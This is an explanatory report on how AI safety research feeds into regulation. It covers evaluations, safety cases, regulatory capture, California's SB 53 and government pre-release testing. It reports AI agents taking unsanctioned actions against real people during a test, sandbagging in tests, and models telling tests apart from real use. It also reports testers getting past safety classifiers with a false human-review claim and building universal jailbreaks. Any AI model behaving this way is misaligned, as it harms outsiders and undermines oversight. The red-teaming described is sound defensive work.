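# AI safety research in policy, and the trade-off between safety requirements and the pace of innovation

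## What safety research offers rule-makers, and why speed is a problem

Applied AI safety research tests AI systems, measures their risks and develops safeguards. Most of it now concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build these models do much of this research. Universities, non-profit groups and, since 2023, government institutes do the rest.

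Governments follow AI safety research because they have to decide how to regulate the technology, particularly how much evidence of safety to require before a company releases a new model. Longer testing can uncover more faults, but it also costs money and delays any benefits from the model. Legislators, companies and researchers disagree about how to weigh these effects, and the pace of new releases makes the disagreement harder to settle.

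### What the research produces

The most familiar product of safety research is the result of an evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that it was the second model able to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish.

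An incident analysis looks for the causes of something that went wrong. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a test, and attributes the behaviour partly to how staff had set up the test.

Risk estimates go beyond what a model can do to cover how likely harm is and how bad it would be, and they are often rough. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, records that several companies tested new models in 2025 and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards.

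Safety research also produces safeguards, such as removing dangerous material from the data before a model is trained on it. In October 2026 AISI reported that this filtering worked well on protein-design models whose parameters anyone can download, but that further training by a user might undo its effect.

The last kind of output is methods for testing models. For example, AISI's free tool optstop continues an evaluation where the results are still uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. AISI has also found that an agent's measured ability changes when testers let it use more computing power, so a legal duty to "test" a model leaves much undecided unless someone specifies how to test it.

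### Who can bind a company

Several kinds of organisation produce this research or act on it, and few of them can make a developer do anything.

| Body | Example | Power over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | US Congress; European Parliament and Council | Makes binding law |
| Regulator | European Commission, for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act | Enforces the law, within the powers the legislature gave it |
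| Government testing institute | AISI; its US counterpart, CAISI | None of its own: tests by agreement, and advises |
| Standards body | ISO; CEN and CENELEC in Europe | Publishes voluntary standards, which bind only where a law or contract takes them up |
| Research institute | Universities; METR, a non-profit evaluator | None: publishes, advises, and tests unreleased models when a developer allows it |
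| Developer | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Decides what to train and release, and can set limits on itself |

The testing institutes are the newest of these bodies and look the most like regulators, but they are not regulators. AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 frontier models. Developers voluntarily give it access to models before release.

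CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes its remit as making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and helping industry write voluntary standards. The remit also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so the centre officially takes a side in part of the dispute. In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for evaluations before release. By November the centre had been renamed CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" replacing "AI". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill,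 2026) reported the same change of vocabulary across the federal government. NIST still lists assessments under the older name.

Neither institute can forbid a release, although the US government has used other legal powers to hold models back. Binding duties come from legislation. The EU AI Act, for example, requires developers of general-purpose models that it treats as posing systemic risk to evaluate those models and report serious incidents. Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to write parts of it into law.

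Legislators have the power to regulate AI models but lack much of what developers know about them. A developer knows what data it used, which problems came up during training and how the model performed on internal tests, and much of that never leaves the company. A legislature can require companies to disclose this information, but it first has to know what to ask for.

### Arguing that a system is safe

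A regulator cannot judge whether a model is safe enough from a test score alone; someone has to explain how the score bears on safety. Safety assurance is the evidence and argument a developer offers to justify confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its most developed form is the safety case, which sets out the argument and supporting evidence in writing for a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Regulations from 1992 require UK offshore energy operators to produce them, and carmakers and hospitals have also adopted the method.

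Many safety cases have three kinds of part. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, define a claim as a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence as an artefact that establishes trustworthy facts, and an argument as the rule that leads from the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer has to show that a new chatbot will not put serious cyberattacks within reach of amateurs. A miniature case, with invented figures, might run:

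- **Claim:** the model, as released, cannot guide an amateur through a complete attack on a defended company network.
- **Argument:** a complete attack is a chain of steps. A model that cannot finish an easier practice version of the chain, even with good tools and plenty of time, will not finish the real one.
- **Evidence:** in 100 runs on simulated networks with weak defences, the model never got past the third of ten steps.

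A critic would challenge the argument by asking whether the testers allowed enough computing power and whether the model performed below its ability, which researchers have seen in tests and call sandbagging. The critic might also ask whether a skilled amateur working with the model could do what the model could not do alone. Answering each question requires a further claim with its own evidence, which is why real safety cases grow long. Feakins and colleagues fault one published template for resting the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A reader of such a case can see that the developer ran tests, but not why those tests should be enough to support the claim.

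Something can be "acceptably safe" and still carry risk. British safety regulation follows the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever owns the risk keeps reducing it until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Applying this principle requires at least a rough estimate of a harm's probability and severity. For the worst harms feared from frontier models, these estimates are weak, and the calculation can become impossible. Feakins and colleagues observe that if there were even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite.

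They also think AI researchers have borrowed only part of the method. In older industries a safety case begins with the design and stays in use until the system is retired, whereas most AI safety cases start with a finished model and focus on whether tests have found anything dangerous. An aircraft is safe to fly, they argue, because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and trials without a crash are only one part of the safety case. Lee and colleagues put more weight on what is new about AI. Aircraft engineers specify behaviour in advance, but AI developers discover much of what a model can do after they have trained it, and a supplier may update the model an application uses without giving the application's owner any say. Both criticisms imply that a safety case written once, at release, will soon be out of date.

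### Checking before release and watching afterwards

Pre-deployment testing evaluates a system before its release to users, when the developer can still repair, restrict or shelve it. But testers have to guess how people will use it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, including unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable versions. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, so good behavior during testing is weaker evidence than it used to be.

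After release, the developer and others can monitor a system by watching for misuse, collecting incident reports, and retesting it as people discover new ways to misuse it. Monitoring covers real use, but it may detect a problem only after someone has been harmed. By then, businesses that have built products on the model will not want it suddenly withdrawn. If the developer has published the model's parameters for download, it cannot recall the copies.

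AISI therefore tests models before and after launch, and Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* lists post-deployment assessments among the aims of the American agreements. Models can also affect outsiders before release. In AISI's incident of July 2026, agents approached strangers on the open internet while running in a configuration that no customer could buy.

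### Months against years

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 about five months later, on 9 November. OpenAI released models at a similar rate. AISI published its evaluation of GPT-5.5 in the spring, then tested a GPT-5.6 model, and was reporting on the behaviour of GPT-6 Astra by 28 September.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, one of the first comprehensive laws on AI, in 2021, and the Council gave it final approval in May 2024 (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, *Position*, 2024). ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when the text was already under negotiation. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, a developer would make about seven releases in three years. The Act's duties apply in stages after approval, and the European technical standards meant to explain how to meet them have been delayed.

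AISI's staff discovered their incident on 28 July 2026, described the resulting security changes on 1 October and published an analysis of the model's motives and failures of oversight on 23 October. Turning a finding into a rule takes far longer, and by then the finding may be out of date. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Models released since then have exceeded that figure.

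In AISI's tests on cyber tasks, the best freely downloadable models in mid-2026 performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. A legislature that restricts access to a dangerous ability in closed models may therefore have only about half a year before a downloadable model offers something similar.

Laws can also demand more than the science can yet support. The AI Act requires developers of the highest-risk general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues compared such requirements with the technical literature and found that many risks had no evaluation, and that where one existed, it was unclear how well it measured what it was supposed to.

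Long before frontier models, Collingridge (1980) argued in *The social control of technology* that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and that by the time the effects are plain, the technology is often too deeply embedded in society and the economy to control easily. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people have built it into products and used it at scale, which also makes it hard to change. Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could easily correct when they turned out to be wrong, rather than rely on better forecasting.

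Frontier AI is already embedded in daily life and business. At the start of 2026, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and applications in health care, finance and education relied on a handful of models. Yet each new model has abilities that its developers do not fully understand. Regulators therefore face ignorance and entrenchment together, a position close to what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". The problem is eased somewhat because developers can still hold back each new model, and a check at release does not require unwinding the whole industry.

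People who want stricter checks fear serious harm that a test or a rule could have prevented, while those who want lighter checks fear that society will lose useful products and discoveries or wait years for them. The White House sided with the second group in its June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

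## How research findings reach regulators and legislators

Most AI safety research is public, but busy officials seldom find new papers on their own. They usually learn about a paper when someone cites it in a comment on a proposed rule or in a policy document, when a scientific review includes it, or when an expert who knows the work advises or joins the government. Each route misses some findings, and companies and funders can influence which ones reach officials.

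Critics of industry influence often speak of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators are steered towards the interests of those regulated and away from the public interest. Capture is hard to prove, because a rule that an industry likes may also be a good one. Knowing who supplied which information to whom makes it easier to judge.

### Comments on proposed rules

Before a US federal agency finalizes a rule, it generally has to publish a draft, invite written comments from anyone, and consider them. Agencies also invite comments earlier, while gathering information. The notice and the comments go into a public file called a docket. A researcher can submit a finding this way to the responsible officials without knowing anyone at the agency.

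Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined the evidence people supply on AI in this way. They searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies that focused strongly on AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. These dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were under two pages, most of them from individuals, and also removed mass-campaign duplicates and files without readable text, which left 2,664 comments.

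The researchers then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract every sentence that cited something, together with its source, giving it separate instructions for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. They checked its output against 101 comments they had annotated by hand. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed and false citations and is 1 when there are neither, was between 0.81 and 0.86 for the citations themselves. Errors of that size would distort a comparison between groups only if the model did worse on some groups' comments than on others'.

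Just over half of the 26,540 citations were to websites and about a fifth were to research articles. Government documents and legal sources made up the rest. Longer comments contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues used a regression that adjusts for comment length and for differences between organisations and between dockets. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table gives other commenters' citation rates as multiples of the business rate.

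| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 | about 8 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Civil society group | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government body | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | no clear difference |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 | no clear difference | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individual | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

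Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited law and government documents far more than companies did. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which associations argue the legal case and companies speak from experience.

In one theory of regulatory capture, called "information capture", companies gain control of a rule by submitting more technical material than anyone else can produce or check. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in public comments alone, but they may have missed some of it because of how they categorized citations. They counted a developer's link to test results on its own website as a website citation, the same as a commenter's link to a news story, and much of what companies publish about frontier models appears on their websites.

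Preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles (1,867 of 4,451). The raw share ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups, but the differences between types of commenter disappeared once the researchers accounted for variation among individual organisations. By the time of the study, 43.5% of the 921 distinct preprints had passed peer review, and some of the others were too recent to have done so.

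Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between types of commenter in how much they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so most, as earlier researchers had found in food companies' submissions on public health. Of 779 commenters, 55.8% cited themselves at least once, and 38 accounted for 54.8% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Preprints made up 64% of businesses' citations of their own research papers, compared with 38.5% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

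The paper's title comes from a distinction between "issue advocates", who use evidence to narrow the choice to the policy they favour, and "honest brokers", who set out a wider range of options. Tran and colleagues class civil society groups as honest brokers because they cite every kind of source heavily. That inference is weak because the data do not record which policies a comment supported, and a campaign group can cite forty varied sources that all support the same policy.

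The researchers also could not test whether any of this evidence changed a rule. They did not record how commenters used each citation, they do not know how officials responded, and many of the dockets have not led to regulation. Work on other subjects gives some idea of how often comments change rules. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Love studied 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. As Tran and colleagues report, about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

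The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?*, an older study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. The two studies count different things, so they do not conflict. A safety researcher probably has a better chance of correcting a definition than of reversing a policy, though a definition can matter a great deal in a rule about testing.

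Companies have other ways to reach officials. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means steering which problems and solutions get discussed. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. These counts reflect what experts worry about and don't measure how much each channel has changed policy. Still, a company that has helped set the agenda may have less need to cite research once a regulator opens a docket for comments.

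### Citations in policy documents

Citations also show which studies officials and their advisers use in their own writing. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, analysed 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations, such as the United Nations and the World Bank, had cited in policy documents between 2015 and 2023. Only 0.71% of papers published since 2015 had been cited directly in a policy document, but 93.3% had at least an indirect link to one through a chain of citations.

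Policy documents were much more likely to cite a paper if they had cited its authors' earlier work. The chance passed 10% when at least one author had eight or more earlier papers with policy citations. To test whether popular subjects explained this advantage, Asatani and colleagues paired papers by the most influential climate modellers with papers by other people on nearly the same subjects. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the influential modellers' papers and 28.1% of the others. Subject matter therefore explains little of the gap, though differences in quality might explain some of it. More than a third of these influential modellers had also written for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science for governments.

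Influence on policy is less concentrated in AI than in climate modelling. The most-cited 0.62% of climate modellers, 258 people, accounted for 30% of the climate modelling papers that policy documents cited. In data science and AI, the most-cited 3.5% of authors accounted for the same share of their field's cited papers, and the 300 most influential had no tightly connected core. An unknown AI researcher may therefore have had a better chance of being heard by policymakers than an unknown climate modeller. But the data stop in 2023, before governments had set up regular scientific reviews of AI, and such reviews could create a tightly connected core like the one in climate science.

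Citation counts miss much of the influence research has on policy, because officials can rely on a finding without citing it. They can also cite a paper that had no bearing on their decision. Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, examined 17.5 million documents in Overton, the database used in most research on policy citations, and found scholarly references in only 7.7% of them.

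Overton may also undercount the newest AI research, because it identifies papers by looking them up in Crossref, a registry of permanent identifiers. arXiv, which hosts most AI preprints, registers its papers elsewhere. *Mapping science in artificial intelligence policy development* (Cabral and Salles-Filho, 2024), which used Overton, found that AI policy documents cited mostly high-impact journals such as *Nature* and *Science*, with American research at the centre.

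The findings of Suh and Byrne (2025) differ. Tran and colleagues summarise them as showing that preprint citation in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024, close to the share in public comments. The 40% figure and the public-comment share may not measure the same thing. In a related study, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025) counted the share of publications on AI and policy that cited any preprint, whereas Tran and colleagues counted individual citations.

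Officials have a reason to read preprints. Peer review can take six months to two years, as Suh and colleagues note, and new models come out faster than that. But a legislator's staff may not be able to tell a sound preprint from a poor one.

Preprints may also have more trouble gaining support from both parties in the US Congress. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) examined papers with at least two citations in congressional documents and think tank publications. Only 6.7% were cited by both the Republican and Democratic sides, compared with the 14.1% expected if party made no difference. In computer science, the rate was 20–25% of that expected by chance. Papers cited by both sides tended to be older and were less often preprints. The congressional documents run only to January 2021, before AI safety became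 a prominent issue in Congress, but these patterns suggest that a field that relies on new, unreviewed work starts at a disadvantage.

Officials can only cite what researchers have studied, and companies do much of that research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five leading companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It found 1,178 on safety and reliability. The companies' research increasingly concerned work done before release, such as testing models and training them to behave as intended, while their attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined. The paper also found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation, addictive features and copyright.

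Companies may have innocent reasons for this pattern, since they have access to unreleased models and outsiders usually do not. But they also have records of how people use their products, and outside researchers cannot study addictive features properly without those records. Strauss and colleagues therefore want developers to give external researchers access to deployment data. Without that access, regulators who follow the literature will learn more about how models perform in testing than about how they affect users.

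### The International AI Safety Report

Few officials have time to read hundreds of papers, so governments also commission reviews of the science. The best known on this subject is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first full edition came out in January 2025, before a summit in Paris, and the second came out in February 2026, before the summit in India. The team published two shorter updates in between.

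Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern machine learning, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Specialists review early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior researchers, civil society groups, companies, and a panel nominated by countries and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept. AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, provide the secretariat.

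Under this procedure, governments can see and criticise the text but cannot veto it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 edition, and all had an interest in how it described the risks of their products. The writers' control over the text is the main safeguard against pressure from governments or companies, but it may also make the report easier for a government to disown. The 2026 edition lists China among the nominating countries but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

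In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) calls the report the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy. Bommasani distinguishes synthesis, which gathers what researchers have found, from consensus, which is general agreement among experts, and argues that AI has no established process for reaching consensus.

The IPCC chooses authors from open nominations, brings them together repeatedly to argue out their differences, and has them express any remaining uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI conference, should run a similar process. Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money, and suggests managing this with conflict-of-interest rules.

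An agreed position would be harder for a legislator to dismiss, but it would take longer to reach. The IPCC has produced six main reports in 37 years. Bengio's team works to a yearly schedule and does not require its sources to be peer reviewed, judging them instead on their originality, their impact and how openly they describe their methods and limits. Even so, parts of its February 2026 report were out of date within months. There is now also a UN scientific panel on AI, which may take over some of this work.

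The scope of the review also affects what governments learn from it. The 2025 edition discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition left these out to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because the UN panel was expected to cover broader concerns. The narrower scope allows more depth on cyberattacks and biological weapons, but it omits some of the subjects that Strauss and colleagues found were already thinly researched.

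The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, makes no policy recommendations. This helps keep governments involved even when they disagree about regulation, but it leaves the work of turning the findings into rules to a separate process. Sometimes the same people take part in both. Bengio, for example, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. It is difficult to separate the report's effect on legislation from the influence of the people who wrote it.

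### California: from a veto to a statute

California is an unusually clear case of a government asking experts for advice and then legislating on it. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, co-sponsored the bill.

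Large parts of the technology industry fought the bill. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* treats their campaign as a test of the industry's sincerity, because companies that had welcomed government expertise in general opposed even baseline requirements on a narrow class of models. Some academics also opposed the bill, fearing it would harm open research and small developers.

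Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not they were used in risky settings, while smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and asked a group of experts to help. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

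The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued its final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The group took no position on any particular bill. It drew lessons from industries such as tobacco and oil, where companies had known about harms long before the public did, and from research on how little AI developers disclosed about their models. New models came out between the draft and the final version, and the group added that evidence that they might contribute to weapons risks had grown.

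Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. In July he added transparency requirements, crediting the group's recommendations. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| What the expert group recommended | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Developers should disclose more about their safety practices and testing | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it; all frontier developers must publish a report with each new model |
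| Law should protect whistleblowers | Protects employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks; large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Outside researchers should be able to evaluate models, with legal protection | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators; no duty to use them and no new legal protection for researchers |
| Government should collect reports of harmful events | Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office |
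| Thresholds should fit the purpose of a rule and be open to revision | Duties depend on training computation and, for the heaviest ones, revenue; a state department reviews the definitions each year |

Legislators put the group's advice on disclosure into the statute almost unchanged but kept little of its advice on outside evaluation. Before the final vote, they removed a requirement in the July version of SB 53 for yearly independent audits from 2030.

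The resemblance does not prove that the report caused the law, because SB 1047 already contained whistleblower protection and incident reporting, and several companies had promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks. The group may have contributed by identifying which parts of the earlier bill had enough expert support for the governor to accept. Legislators then left out most of what the industry had disliked, including the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

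Whether this counts as capture depends partly on how one views the safety frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to follow frameworks they write themselves. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety techniques and evaluation frameworks to influence the law as well as to reduce harm. They make a similar argument about privacy technologies such as federated learning, which trains a model on data that stay on users' devices. A company using it might argue that rules on data collection do not apply because it never collected the data. A company might similarly persuade a legislature that its own safety framework makes a stricter standard unnecessary.

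A company can abandon a voluntary promise whenever it likes, but California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The law also made it easier for outsiders to compare what companies had promised with what they did. A safeguard can still be useful if a company adopted it to avoid regulation. But SB 53 leaves developers considerable room to write vague commitments, and those that want to avoid penalties have a reason to do so.

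Expert groups like this one can work quickly when a politician wants an answer. But the governor chose the leaders and the occasion, and neither he nor the legislature was required to act on what they wrote. Ideas also spread between such groups through personal connections. The two lead writers of the California report, Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, both belong to the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*.

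### Researchers who advise or join government

Researchers can also bring knowledge into government by working there. This may be the only practical way to convey some of what they know, such as how a test can go wrong or which part of a company's claim to question. Papers usually leave this out, and a legislative assistant with two days to write an amendment cannot commission a new paper.

Some researchers take permanent government jobs. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at what is now CAISI in April 2024. Others come on secondment, which is a loan from their usual employer, or on fellowships that place scientists in government offices, typically for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Congress on such fellowships since 1973. Congress has particularly needed them since 1995,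 when it stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment.

Governments compete for these people with companies that pay far more. In a policy brief for Mila, von Knebel writes that regulators may be able to foresee new risks only with help from people close to frontier development, but that the public loses control if private companies become the sole judges of what regulators need to know. Some experts who enter government also expect to return to the industry, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it, and the government may lose a fellow's knowledge when the fellow leaves.

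Outside funding is another concern. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared the fellows would steer legislators towards catastrophic risks and towards licensing rules that might favour the leading developers. Two months later Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping pay for AAAS fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices. Open Philanthropy has also funded many think tanks and academic centres that write about AI policy, so legislators may hear similar advice from groups that look independent of one another.

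Defenders of the fellowships point out that the host office supervises the fellow and can ignore the advice. They also argue that without this money, Congress would have less technical knowledge and rely more on lobbyists. Both points have merit, but neither addresses how funders select fellows. A funder can affect policy without instructing fellows, by supporting people who already think that one kind of risk matters most.

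The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, extends the worry about regulatory capture to campaigners with no commercial interest. It uses the economic image of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which Baptists campaign on moral grounds to ban Sunday alcohol sales and bootleggers profit from the ban. On this view, advocacy groups that persuade legislators to concentrate on AI's harms can make it easier for large companies to shape the resulting rules and raise their smaller rivals' costs. This is a real risk when rules are drafted, but it does not show that a particular safety rule lacks merit. A legislator would still have to ask whether the rule reduces harm and whether a small developer could comply with it.

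The proposed remedies can conflict. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, and stronger transparency and ethics requirements. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* draws on campaigns against the tobacco, pharmaceutical and oil industries, and calls for binding rules on how government and industry interact. Strictly separating government from industry would reduce conflicts of interest but also exclude some of the people who understand frontier models best. Publishing who pays each adviser has a much smaller downside, but it does not by itself give an office another source of advice.

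A government can also pay for its own experts, as Britain does at AISI, so that ministers get technical advice that no company or foundation has funded.

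## How government test results turn into release decisions

AISI and CAISI cannot forbid a release, so a worrying test result changes a release only if the developer acts on the result or another part of government uses a legal power to intervene. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used such a power to force two Anthropic models off the market three days after their launch. Two weeks later OpenAI held back a model at the White House's request.

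### How the institutes test a model

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 under voluntary agreements with developers, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, and an attacker may later get past the refusal, so testers want to measure the underlying ability too. Some tests take place in classified facilities, and specialists from other agencies can take part.

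Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes this access. Both institutes received early versions of the company's classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests or answers. They also received models with different levels of protection, internal documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' live scores, which testers used to refine their attacks. The testers and the company communicated daily during critical phases.

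The institutes test for the harms that most worry their governments. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before February 2025, lists four subjects: misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons, effects on people and society, the ability to act without supervision, and the strength of safeguards. The quickest tests question the model automatically and use another model to grade the answers. Others give an agent a practical task, such as finding hidden text in a computer system. AISI also pays experts to probe a model and runs studies comparing people who have AI help with people who have only existing tools, such as internet search.

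AISI arranged these methods in three tiers so that it could meet tight deadlines:

| Tier | What testers do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many subjects | A few days, or 1–2 weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out the model's abilities, with some expert probing | 1–2 weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert probing, and sometimes studies with human participants | Several weeks |

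A worrying result in one tier triggers the next. If testers work through the tiers in order, the first two together take two to four weeks, so a 30-day limit would leave 2 to 16 days for work that needs several weeks. Testers can save time by starting before a model is finished, and AISI called the tiers an ideal it was still working towards. A separate, statistical question is whether a month allows enough tests to show that a system is safe.

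The developer and the institute's government see the results, and the public sees some of them. AISI has published findings on several leading models, and NIST has published CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. But NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As a result, outsiders sometimes learn CAISI's conclusions only from the company whose model it tested.

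### When testers find a problem

An institute that finds a weakness reports it to the developer, who decides what to do. Anthropic's 2025 account describes two cases where this worked well. Government testers got past an early classifier by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material, and the company fixed the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards because blocking only that technique would have left similar ones usable.

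The outcome was less satisfactory for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked, and the public could already use the model in ChatGPT.

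AISI also tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two Anthropic models at the centre of the American dispute. In a House of Lords exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways around their safeguards before launch, including flaws that could expose instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. Anthropic alone decided which weaknesses to accept at launch. It said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 and that narrower ones were probably unavoidable. Both accounts can be true, because a narrow weakness may still expose something dangerous.

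The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent launches. In January 2026, a member of Parliament had asked what the government could do if AISI judged that a model might help people build weapons of mass destruction. Kanishka Narayan, the minister responsible for AI, answered that the government believed in regulating AI at the point of use and cited sector-specific laws, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Such laws may apply to a hospital or bank that uses a model, but they do not obviously cover the model's release.

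Narayan has since said that the government would consider a legal duty to test before deployment if one proved necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, wants to go further, with a dedicated regulator that could compel access for testing, set conditions for public release and intervene when harm appears, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

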